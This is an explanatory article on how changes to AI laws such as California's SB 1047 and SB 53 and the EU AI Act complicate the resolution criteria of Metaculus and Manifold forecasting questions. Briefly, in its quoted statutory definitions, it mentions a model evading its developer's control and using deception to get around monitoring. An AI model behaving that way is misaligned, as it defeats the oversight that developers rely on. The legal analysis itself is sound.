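# How vetoes, amendments, preemption and delays of AI laws affect forecasting questions

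## How forecasting questions borrow from statutes

People answer a forecasting question by giving the probability of a future event, and the question comes with written rules for deciding later whether the event happened. A typical question is whether Brent crude oil will top $140 a barrel before May 2022. Several websites collect answers, including Metaculus, where forecasters enter probabilities and earn scores once the outcome is clear, and Manifold, where traders bet play money and the market price serves as the probability.

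Questions about harm from AI are harder to write than questions about oil prices because nobody publishes a daily measure of catastrophe. The writer has to decide how many deaths count, how much damage counts, and how large a part the AI must have played. Legislatures have already debated these thresholds, so writers often borrow theirs by citing a bill or an act. But these laws keep changing. Between 2024 and 2026, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models that several questions cited; New York rewrote its RAISE Act after the governor had signed it; the EU postponed part of its AI Act; and politicians in Washington repeatedly sought preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Many questions that relied on these texts were open at the time.

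### Criteria and annulment

Resolution criteria are the written rules that determine whether a question resolves as Yes, No or annulled. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Its administrators follow the written text wherever they can and almost never take a question's background paragraphs into account. They do this for fairness, because if two people read the same criteria carefully but understand the question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

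Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to settle the question, a test they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question that cites a statute can pass this test on the day it opens and fail it a year later if the statute has been amended, because the clairvoyant could see an incident but not know which version of the statute to apply to it.

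Annulment means ending a question without an answer. On a scoring site nobody gets a score, and on a market traders get their stakes back. Manifold users call it resolving "N/A" and disagree about when it is fair. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one trader objected to people who complain about ambiguous criteria only after the fact. Since April 2023, Metaculus has had two separate unscored resolutions, "Ambiguous" for cases where the facts are unclear and "Annulled" for cases where the facts are clear but events have overturned an assumption behind the question. Legal change mostly produces the second kind. After a veto, for example, it is clear that the governor vetoed the bill but unclear how to interpret a question about the bill's effects.

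Annulment is routine for conditional questions. Metaculus lets a writer pair two of them, one assuming that an earlier event happens and the other that it doesn't, and it annuls the question whose assumption turns out false. If the earlier event is a bill becoming law and the governor vetoes it, Metaculus doesn't score any forecasts on the question that assumed the bill would become law.

### Words, existence, dates and machinery

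The simplest loan from a statute is its words. SB 53, the law on frontier AI models that California enacted in September 2025, supplies a good specimen. As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of these ways:

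- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A question might then read: "Before 2030, will a single incident of a kind listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk kill or seriously injure more than 50 people?" It depends on California only for its wording. The definition is an imperfect fit because SB 53 defines a risk, which can exist without anyone being harmed, while the question is about an event. The definition also has exclusions, including one for lawful activity of the federal government, which a writer who copies only the numbers would leave out.

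Other questions depend on whether a bill becomes law, and hardly at all on its content. Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047 … be enacted before October 1, 2024?*, a copy of a Metaculus question, resolved No. Questions can also depend on a law remaining in force. Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* resolves No if California repeals or materially alters SB 53 before a qualifying federal statute takes effect. This rule avoids annulling the question, but a No could then mean either that Congress never acted or that California changed its own law first.

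Forecasting questions can also borrow dates from statutes. For example, "Will any EU country fine a company over a high-risk AI system within a year of the day when the AI Act's duties for such systems begin to apply?" has a deadline that depends on the Act's starting date. In early 2025, that deadline would have been August 2, 2027. When the EU later moved the starting date, the deadline would have moved with it, but a question that said "by August 2, 2027" would have kept the old one.

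Finally, a question can rely on the reports, findings and penalties that result from a law. SB 53 requires developers to report each critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A question writer could therefore ask, "Will the office's first annual report record at least one critical safety incident?"

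A forecasting question can use a state agency's count of the critical safety incidents reported under California's SB 53. Some of these incidents involve no injury. For example, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring qualifies if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may have no way to check the total. The agency may also designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent. A developer can then comply with SB 53 by following that rule, even if it requires no report to California. The state's count could therefore fall to zero while incidents continued and the text of SB 53 stayed the same.

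*Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes the more familiar version of this problem, in which a question relies on a media outlet's reporting and the outlet ceases to exist. The longer a question stays open, the more likely something like this is to happen.

### Fixed and live references

A question writer who borrows a statute's wording also has to choose between a fixed and a live reference. A fixed reference, such as "SB 53 as enacted on September 29, 2025", uses the wording as it stood on a stated date. A live reference, such as "SB 53 as it reads on the resolution date", includes any amendments in effect when the question is resolved. A question that says only "as defined in SB 53" could be read either way.

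Lawyers have long faced this problem because statutes cite other statutes. They call a reference static if it keeps the cited text as it stood when the reference was enacted, and dynamic if it follows later changes. *Repairing the Reference Canon* (Hartnett 2025) traces the American rule to *Kendall v. United States* (1838). In February 1801 Congress gave a new court in the District of Columbia the same powers as the federal circuit courts, whose powers it had just expanded in another act. It repealed that other act a year later. The Supreme Court treated the reference as static and held that the District's court kept its 1801 powers, as though Congress had copied the repealed text in full into the second law. Chief Justice Taney dissented because he thought the plain meaning was that the court's powers should change with those of the circuit courts.

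The modern American rule treats a reference to a general body of law as dynamic and a reference to a particular statute by title or section number as static. California's courts have used the same distinction, as in a 1989 passage from *In re Oluwa* quoted on the legal research site Alexi. Hartnett thinks the static part of the rule made sense when judges had to look up acts in chronological volumes, but makes much less sense now that a code gathers the current text in one place.

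Other legal systems start from the opposite presumption. Under the rule in Iowa Legislature's *References to other statutes* (2014), a reference to another Iowa statute includes later amendments unless the legislature expresses a contrary intent. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who draft EU laws, also treats references to EU acts as dynamic unless the drafter states otherwise. If a later act replaces the cited one, the reference moves to the new act. If the EU repeals the cited act without replacing it, interpretation has to fill the gap. In Wales, however, an act's reference to an EU instrument includes amendments made before the act received Royal Assent but not later ones, according to the explanatory notes to the *Legislation (Wales) Act 2019*. The notes distinguish this from an "ambulatory" reference, the Welsh term for one that includes later amendments.

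So a forecaster used to EU law and one used to Californian law could reasonably read the same bare citation in opposite ways, and the question might be annulled. A few words in the question can prevent this. The administrative rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation By Reference* adopts outside regulations "as of the date specified" and excludes later amendments or editions, and a question writer could copy this wording almost unchanged.

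Whether a live or fixed reference is better depends on what the question writer wants to learn. Dorf (2008), in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, describes lawmakers who adopt another jurisdiction's law together with all its future changes. They save work and may end up with better rules, but they give up part of their lawmaking power. A live reference in a forecasting question involves a similar tradeoff. It keeps the question in line with current law, but a legislature can change the threshold after people have forecast. A fixed reference keeps the threshold constant, but that threshold may gradually stop matching what any jurisdiction regulates.

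Live references also raise a problem of timing, as in *Brown v. United States*, a 2024 Supreme Court case that Hartnett discusses at length. The Armed Career Criminal Act sets a 15-year minimum sentence for some people who illegally possess a gun and have three earlier convictions for serious drug offenses. It refers to the Controlled Substances Act for its list of drugs, which the Attorney General updates every year. The government argued that the list in force at the time of the earlier drug crime should apply. One defendant wanted the list from the time of the gun crime, and the other wanted the list from the day of sentencing. The Court sided with the government, six to three.

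A forecasting question that borrows a statute's definition can use the law as it stands on the day the question opens, the day of the incident or the day of resolution. Suppose an AI incident in March injures 60 people, the legislature raises the injury threshold from 50 to 100 in June, and the question resolves in December. Under a live reference, which follows amendments until resolution, the answer is No, even though the incident met the legal threshold when it happened. To avoid this, the question writer can tie the definition to the law in force on the day of the incident.

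A borrowed definition can also change because of something it cites. In *Brown*, the gun law cited a definition that in turn cited the drug schedules, and the schedules changed. SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" similarly depends on its definition of a frontier model, currently one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the frontier model definition. The recommendations change nothing until the legislature acts on them, but a writer who wants a fixed reference to "catastrophic risk" should also fix the definitions it relies on.

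### How a bill becomes a duty

Much of the confusion in questions about a law's existence and dates comes from treating "the law passed" as a single event. In California, a legislator introduces a bill, committees examine it, and the full house votes. Legislators may amend the bill several times along the way, according to the California Energy Commission's overview of the process. The second house then repeats the procedure, and if it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. Most bills need 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly.

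The bill then goes to the governor, who normally has 12 days to sign it, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* adds that the legislature has 60 days to override a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The SB 1047 question on Manifold required the governor's signature, so under its literal criteria it would have resolved No even if the bill had become law unsigned. A question that asks whether a bill has failed should specify whether a veto is enough or the override period must also run out.

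Most new California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year, and urgency measures take effect at once. Enforcement comes later, if at all. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, but a penalty requires a violation and someone to pursue it. In New York, the governor may sign a bill whose text is already due to change, after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it through a follow-up law called a chapter amendment. This happened with the RAISE Act.

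In the EU, the European Commission proposes a regulation, and the Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, each examine it and may amend it. Negotiators often reach a deal in informal meetings called trilogues. The Parliament and the Council must still formally approve that deal, according to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, although headlines tend to announce the law as soon as the deal is reached. After adoption, the EU publishes the regulation in the Official Journal, its legal gazette. The regulation enters into force, becoming part of the legal order, on the twentieth day after publication unless the text names another date. A particular duty binds those it covers from its application date, which can be years later.

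The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. According to SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), the original text set these application dates: February 2, 2025 for the first two chapters, August 2, 2025 for several others, August 2, 2026 as the general date, and August 2, 2027 for one class of high-risk systems. So for years, "Is the AI Act in force?" had a different answer from "Do its duties apply?"

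The law that postponed some of those duties, usually called the AI omnibus, went through the same stages quickly. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), it was proposed in November 2025, reached a political deal in May 2026, was adopted by the Parliament on June 16 and by the Council on June 29, and was published on July 24. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives July 27 as the date it entered into force, six days before the old general application date. The old dates remained law until it entered into force, even after the political deal. The omnibus also amended the AI Act's definition of a "safety component", which helps decide which systems count as high-risk. The recitals of European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explain that the definition was too unclear.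 A question that opened before the amendment and has a live reference to that term now applies a different test.

### Which questions still have an answer

The table below shows how five legal events affect the four dependencies, with the first dependency split by type of reference. "Replacement" means that the legislature repeals a law and enacts another in its place. "No" in the table means that the criteria can no longer be applied unless the writer supplied a default. Many writers do, typically by having the question resolve as No if the event hasn't happened by the deadline. Such a question always gets an answer, but the answer may be uninformative. For example, if the agency that was supposed to count incidents never gets that job, we can't tell from a No whether incidents occurred.

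| What the question takes | Veto | Amendment | Replacement | Delay | Preemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words, fixed reference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words, live reference | Unclear: there is no statute to read | Yes, under the new wording | Unclear, unless the criteria accept a successor | Yes | Usually: the text tends to stay on the books |
| Legal existence | Yes, and the answer is No barring an override; "if it becomes law" questions end in annulment | Yes, if the criteria identify the law by name or number | Unclear whether the successor counts | Yes for "enacted"; "in effect" may have to wait | Yes for "enacted"; unclear for "in effect" |
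| Dates | No: the clock never starts | Yes, unless the amendment removes the date | Unclear: old date or new | Yes, on the new date if the question follows the law, on the old one if the writer typed it in | Unclear: the day arrives but the duty may not bind |
| Official machinery | No: no agency has the job | Yes, if the reporting duty survives | Only if the successor's reports are close enough | Only if the report arrives before the deadline | Doubtful: reporting may stop |

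The top row is uniform because a question that borrows only a bill's wording on a fixed date doesn't depend on what happens to the bill afterward. A veto or a federal override can't change what the text was that day. The question writer does have to identify the version, since a bill may go through several, and keep other dependencies out. If the question also requires a state agency to confirm that the incident met the definition, it depends on machinery as well, and the bottom row applies too.

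## Definitions that change while a bill is pending

A bill keeps the number it gets at introduction even as its text changes. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a page from a service that tracks legislation, lists twelve versions of SB 1047: the original of February 7, 2024, ten amended versions from March 20 to August 22, and the enrolled version of September 3, the final text that both houses had passed. Anyone who wrote "as defined in SB 1047" in early March had only the first version and couldn't know what the other eleven would contain.

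Suppose that an unsupervised AI agent attacks the computers that run a regional power grid during a heat wave. Seventy people die, nobody else is seriously hurt, and property damage comes to $50 million. Suppose also that the model behind the agent was large and expensive enough to fall under every version of SB 1047 and SB 53, and that the attack would have been much harder without it. Whether this incident counts as the kind of disaster the bills describe depends on the date of the version used.

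### SB 1047 in 2024

The table compares the introduced version of State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), with the enrolled version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | February 7 | September 3 | Month of the main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main term for the danger | "Hazardous capability" | "Critical harm" | June |
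| Threshold for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | June |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing | June |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | August |
| Who receives incident reports | A new Frontier Model Division | The Attorney General | August |

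Under the February version of the bill, a model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to enable one of four listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. The bill defined "critical harm" by referring to the same list. The grid attack does not clearly fit any item on the list. The item on cyberattacks required $500 million in damage, regardless of deaths, and the grid attack involves only $50 million. The item on crimes by autonomous models had the same threshold, and the item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons does not apply. The remaining item covered other threats of comparable severity, and careful readers could disagree about whether 70 deaths are comparable to $500 million in damage.

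The bill used the term "hazardous capability" until June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, explains that the bill had alternated between that term and "critical harm" and that the committee's amendments would use only "critical harm." The committee presented this as simpler language, but the same amendments also changed the substance by adding "mass casualties" as an alternative to the $500 million threshold in the items on cyberattacks and autonomous crime. The grid attack then counted as a critical harm if 70 deaths are mass casualties, a phrase the enrolled bill doesn't define. A question writer who borrowed the definition to avoid picking a number of deaths would still have had to pick one.

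The committee also dropped the comparison with a world without the model. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that stabs people to death, which the old wording might not have covered because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener had meant the comparison to exclude information that people could find elsewhere, so the amendments excluded publicly accessible information directly. The committee called this imperfect and recorded Wiener's promise to keep working on it. A reader in June could tell from this that the definition would probably change again.

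In August, SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information was narrowed. Nathan Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that the exclusion now covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get. If someone used a model's expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to release a bioweapon, that would be a critical harm. Under the June wording, a lawyer could have argued that it wasn't, since the papers were public.

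The definition of a covered model also changed several times, once to correct a mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 text, has a footnote about the words "in 2024", which the drafters had meant to delete. Read literally, the words limited the 10^26 test to models trained in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its April 16 text, moved them to the performance test, where they made sense. Under that test, the bill covered a model if its training run was big enough to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. A forecasting question tied to the March text would have kept the mistake.

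The June 5 text replaced the performance test with a cost test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected that this reversed how the bill's coverage would change over time. The performance test would have covered smaller training runs every year, as better algorithms got the same results from less computing, while the cost test would cover fewer runs, because $100 million buys more computing every year. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to drop below $100 million before the end of 2024. A model that took slightly more than 10^26 operations and $80 million to train was therefore covered in May but not in June. The effective compute threshold could also keep rising without any amendment, which Manifold's *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop* expressly did not count. The enrolled bill also raised the dollar figures with California's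 consumer price index from January 2026.

The developer's duty changed more often than the table shows. The original bill let a developer avoid most duties by making a "positive safety determination", for which it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. On April 16 this became a "limited duty exemption". On June 5 the test for the exemption became "reasonable assurance", a phrase the bill already used for developers' safety protocols. Two weeks later the Assembly committee removed the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers would have to assess a model before training it, when they could only assess it by training it. A question like "Will any developer make a positive safety determination under SB 1047?" would therefore have used an outdated term within ten weeks of the bill's introduction, and the exemption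 it referred to would have been gone after about nineteen.

In August, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout the bill. Under the old wording, the protocol had to give grounds for believing that the developer wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new standard concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result. Calvin described it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, the usual standard in accident lawsuits, and said the change recognized that developers can't foresee every harm. The change doesn't affect a question about whether 70 people died, but it does affect one about whether a court will hold the developer liable for the grid attack, because a company that tested diligently and missed the danger has a better defense under the August wording.

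The August amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and they removed the Frontier Model Division, which earlier versions had instructed to publish anonymized incident reports. A question that relied on those reports would have lost its source even if the governor had signed the bill.

### SB 53 in 2025

Wiener's next bill on frontier models, SB 53, changed less often but is just as awkward to quote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote two analyses of it, both titled *SB 53* (2025). The first covers the text of July 8, for a hearing on July 16, and the second covers the text of September 5, for a hearing on September 11.

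| | July 8 text | September 5 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Financial threshold | More than $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, ignoring falls in share value |
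| Models | Any foundation model of a large developer | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| The model's part in a cyberattack | Conducting it or assisting | Conducting it without meaningful human oversight |
| Annual revenue test | None; the committee then added $100 million | More than $500 million, for the heaviest duties |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
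| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |

The grid attack falls below the July threshold but exceeds the September one. A forecaster who read the bill in July and gave a low probability to "an incident of the kind SB 53 describes" would have needed to revisit that probability in September, although nothing about AI had changed.

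The lower number was easy to miss. The September analysis lists the changes legislators made to narrow the bill in response to opponents, but it leaves out the casualty threshold, presumably because halving it made the bill broader. The summaries at the front of both analyses also misstate the threshold as 100 deaths in July and 50 in September, although both definitions count serious injuries too. If the grid attack had seriously injured 40 people in addition to the 70 it killed, the total of 110 would have met the July definition, but a question writer who relied on the summary would have ruled it out.

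The September definition has a lower number but is not broader in every respect. Suppose the agent attacks three grids in one campaign and kills 40 people each time. Under the July text, this is a single course of conduct with 120 deaths. Under the September text, each attack is probably a separate incident, and none reaches 50 deaths. Or suppose a human hacker directs the attack on the single grid and uses the model only for help. If 70 people die, the attack falls short of the July number, and it fails the September definition because a human was in charge. If 120 people die, it meets the July definition but still fails the September one.

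Drafters both changed and moved the part about human involvement. In July, SB 53 defined "dangerous capability" as a separate term, using an earlier version of the list. By September, drafters had revised the list, moved it into the definition of "catastrophic risk" and deleted the separate term. If a forecasting question had asked whether a company would announce a model with a "dangerous capability as defined in SB 53", the new text would no longer have contained the definition needed to resolve it.

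For questions about reporting, the changes to the definition of "critical safety incident" matter most. The July text required a developer to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and any theft or modification of them. The September text required a report only if death or bodily injury resulted. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance that a frontier model's weights will be stolen next year, and a 1% chance that such a theft will happen and cause death or bodily injury, the forecast for "Will a developer have to report a weight theft under SB 53?" should fall from 10% to 1%. The committee described the change as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". For a model's deception of its developer, the September text instead added the condition about increased catastrophic risk.

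The revenue test changed in scope as well as amount. The July 8 text had no revenue test. The committee's amendments added a $100 million threshold to the definition of a "large developer", the only kind of company that had to report incidents. The September text used a $500 million threshold to define a new term, "large frontier developer", and gave those companies the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. It required every "frontier developer" to report incidents, whatever its revenue. So a startup with $60 million in revenue and one very large model would have had to report incidents under the July 8 and September texts, but not under the committee's amendments.

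In July the committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The July text also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. Both provisions were gone by September.

A forecaster could predict SB 53's passage well without following the changes to its text. While the bill was pending, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a critic of SB 1047, put the chance that the governor would sign SB 53 by the end of September at roughly 75%, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The forecast "SB 53 will become law with mandatory audits" needed a much lower probability than a forecast of the signature alone, and the two probabilities can move in opposite directions. Legislators often weaken a bill to win over its opponents, so the amendments that make it more likely to pass also make it less likely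 that the final law will match the wording of an older question.

### Two Manifold questions about SB 1047

Some question writers anticipated that a bill might change before it became law. Mowshowitz's Manifold question *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* (2024) would resolve Yes only if SB 1047 became law "as a substantively similar bill". He wouldn't count a version so weakened that it "essentially does nothing", but would mostly accept lesser changes. He also excluded other bills with similar contents, because he thought the edge cases would be too messy.

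These rules leave two things to Mowshowitz's judgment. He didn't say which version the final bill had to resemble, and by the summer there were several candidates. He also gave two very different standards, since a bill can do a great deal and still differ in substance from the original. After the June amendments, the two standards could give different answers. Mowshowitz called the bill "severely weakened", but he also hoped the change wouldn't matter much in practice, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. A trader could have argued for No on the grounds that the bill's substance had changed. But the bill plainly still did something, and Mowshowitz had said he would be lenient, so he would probably have resolved the question Yes if the governor had signed.

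The other question, Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* (2024), depended on one provision rather than a general judgment about similarity. It asked whether the bill would become law with its "kill switch" requirement. The question writer described this as a capability to stop a model completely, and said it could be read as basically a ban on open-source distribution, since a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

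People disagreed about whether the bill had ever required developers to be able to shut down copies of their models on strangers' computers. The February text required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and its derivatives on all computers within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". That included strangers' computers if "a person" meant anyone, but open-source release was safe if it meant the developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee called the requirement a "kill switch" without settling which reading was correct. The June 5 text replaced "a person" with the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and the Assembly committee's amendments then limited the duty for derivative models to those that the developer controls. Mowshowitz thought this had been the intent all along. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024)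 said that opponents had misrepresented the scope of the kill switch. The Chamber of Commerce, however, had taken the original threat to open-source developers seriously and found the June 5 exceptions hard to interpret.

A commenter on the Manifold question argued that there had never been a kill switch. The question writer first replied that the original wording sounded stronger than the amended one, then conceded that the commenter might be right. On August 23, the day after the last amended text, he confirmed that he would resolve the question No if the bill didn't require developers to shut down derivative models outside their control. This rule was clear, but it came late and wasn't the only reasonable one. The enrolled bill still required every developer of a covered model to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", so a trader who had read only the title could fairly have expected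 the question to resolve Yes if the bill was signed.

After the clarification, the question could resolve Yes only if legislators made the bill stricter again and the governor then signed it. One trader was offering to buy No at a price that implied a 5% chance of Yes, but that price was almost no evidence of whether SB 1047 would become law. The page linked to Mowshowitz's question as a similar but more general one, yet a signature would probably have resolved his question Yes and this one No. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, so neither writer had to decide how to resolve a question about a signed bill.

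## Vetoed bills and the questions that cited SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Vetoes are common in California, where Newsom rejected nearly 16% of the 1,200 bills the Legislature passed that year (CalMatters, 2024). He objected mainly to the bill's definition of the models it covered, and several open forecasting questions had used the same wording.

SB 1047 defined the models it covered by their cost and the amount of computing used to train them. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions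 or handled sensitive data.

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Senator Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act, and promised to work with the Legislature on an alternative. A forecaster reading this in October 2024 might have correctly expected a second bill but wrongly expected it to drop the computing threshold. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

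### Questions about enactment

The veto settled whether SB 1047 would become law, although question writers had defined the event slightly differently. To resolve Yes, Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* required the governor's signature before October 1, 2024. It resolved No, and the copy on Manifold also resolved No on October 1.

People also bet real money on the bill, probably on the exchange Polymarket. Struct, a site that tracks trades on prediction markets, records 519 traders and $554,000 of volume on a contract that would pay out on Yes if SB 1047 became law by 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on September 30. After the veto, the contract stayed open until the deadline in case the Legislature overrode the governor.

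The two deadlines are a minute apart, but the questions depend on different events. If legislators had overridden the veto on September 30, SB 1047 would have become law without a signature, so the contract would have paid out on Yes while the Metaculus question resolved No. If they had overridden it in October, both would have resolved No even though the bill had become law. An October override was legally possible. The 60 days for considering a veto exclude joint recesses, and the session didn't formally end until November 30, according to the California State Assembly (2024). The California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024), dated October 8, lists vetoed bills for reconsideration, with 27 votes required.

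The contract's provision for an override was very unlikely to matter. The Legislature had finished its regular session on August 31, and it would have had little more than a day to reconvene and find a two-thirds majority in each house. Traders priced the contract accordingly, and one bought 500 No shares at 99.9 cents each, paying about $500 for a profit of at most 50 cents.

A question writer who cared more about regulation than about one particular bill could leave out the bill number. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* covered any suitable bill that both houses passed and the governor signed that year, and it resolved Yes on October 4, five days after Newsom signed SB 53. But the looser wording is ambiguous. Its opening sentence covers laws on "AI safety or AI regulation", while its list of conditions mentions only safety. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom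 counted more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days, so the same question about 2024 could have resolved Yes under the opening sentence and No under the conditions.

### The definition of a covered model

Questions about what the bill would do if passed had to quote more of its text. Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models from more than 10 …* is about how many organisations would have covered models in 2029, and its criteria reproduce the bill's whole definition of a "covered model". ETO AGORA's archive entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, contains the same wording and marks the bill as defunct.

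Until the end of 2026, a model could meet the definition in either of two ways:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million;
- someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The developer has to make a reasonable estimate of the costs from the average market price of cloud computing when the training started, not from what it actually paid. A company that owns its chips therefore can't avoid coverage by citing a low electricity bill.

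From January 1, 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the numbers of operations by regulation, and the old numbers would have stayed in place until it did. Inside Global Tech notes that the agency could not have changed the $100 million figure this way, which would have risen with inflation instead. At 3% inflation a year, that figure would have reached $103 million in 2026 and about $116 million by 2030.

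A question can cite the enrolled text of SB 1047 and still not have fixed numbers. The inflation-adjusted dollar amounts are easy to work out even after the veto, because California publishes its consumer price index. The number of operations is more debatable. Since the bill died, the agency will never adopt a regulation changing it, so a literal reader would keep 10^26 indefinitely. If Newsom had signed the bill, the agency might well have changed the number by 2029, but nobody can say what the new number would have been, and the literal reading at least gives an answer.

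The question about organisations also counted "covered model derivatives". The definition of that term has a stranger problem, which the drafters can hardly have intended. It includes unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. But the fine-tuned copies count only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that a university fine-tunes for $50,000 is neither a covered model nor a derivative, although an unmodified copy is a derivative.

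These details could decide the answer to a question that counts organisations. If a company released the weights of a covered model, thousands of firms might download unmodified copies, and the count would pass ten within a day. The question's writer apparently didn't intend this, since under the fine print Microsoft would count separately from OpenAI only if Microsoft had its own model or a large enough fine-tuned one. The writer was still asking traders how to count Google DeepMind and another part of Alphabet, and leaned towards counting them as two.

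### Questions that assumed the bill would pass

None of this had to be settled, because the question about organisations also had a rule that it would resolve N/A if Newsom vetoed the bill. Manifold shows it as annulled on October 22, almost certainly in 2024, which would be 23 days after the veto. The annulment returned all bets, including 200 units of play money that one trader had put on Yes. The trader argued that more than ten organisations already had models as good as GPT-4. This was a weak argument, because the definition depends on computing and cost, and a model can match GPT-4 without reaching either threshold.

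The rule was slightly too broad because, read literally, it would have annulled the question even if the Legislature had overridden the veto and made SB 1047 law. The question's title begins "If passed", which suggests that the question should have remained valid in that case.

A related Manifold question, *If passed, will SB 1047 cover any Open Source model before 2029*, has the same rule, word for word, and nobody had applied it by October 2025. The question excludes models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It stood at 45% in copies of the page from January and October 2025, and the total trading volume was the same in both, so apparently nobody traded in between. By the October copy, a user had commented that the question should resolve N/A.

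The most elaborate of these questions asked whether lawmakers would raise the 10^26 threshold after passing the bill. Its criteria on Manifold cover a long list of events:

| Event | Resolution |
| --- | --- |
| The bill does not pass, or passes without a computing threshold | Annulled |
| The bill passes with a different threshold | The writer edits the question to use the new number |
| Amendment, repeal or replacement leaves a higher threshold on June 1, 2030 | Yes |
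| SB 1047 remains law, or a change leaves a lower threshold on that date | No |
| The threshold stays the same but the duties become stricter | No |
| A federal or other law with much the same effect takes over, with the same or a lower threshold | No, even if California repeals SB 1047 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030, or California's government ceases to function | Annulled |

The question's criteria don't mention a veto, although they do cover the end of humanity. They annul the question if the bill is "not passed". A vetoed bill meets that condition, even though both houses passed SB 1047, because the rest of the criteria treat a passed bill as "the law of the land". SB 53 doesn't prevent the annulment. It has the same sponsor and the same number of operations, but the Legislature passed it as a separate bill in a later session, and it can't have replaced a law that never took effect.

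If Newsom had signed the bill, the criteria would have been harder to apply. The title refers to a rise "before 2030", but the criteria use the threshold on June 1, 2030, so a rise in March 2030 would count under the criteria but not under the title. If the law were repealed and not replaced, there would be no threshold to compare.

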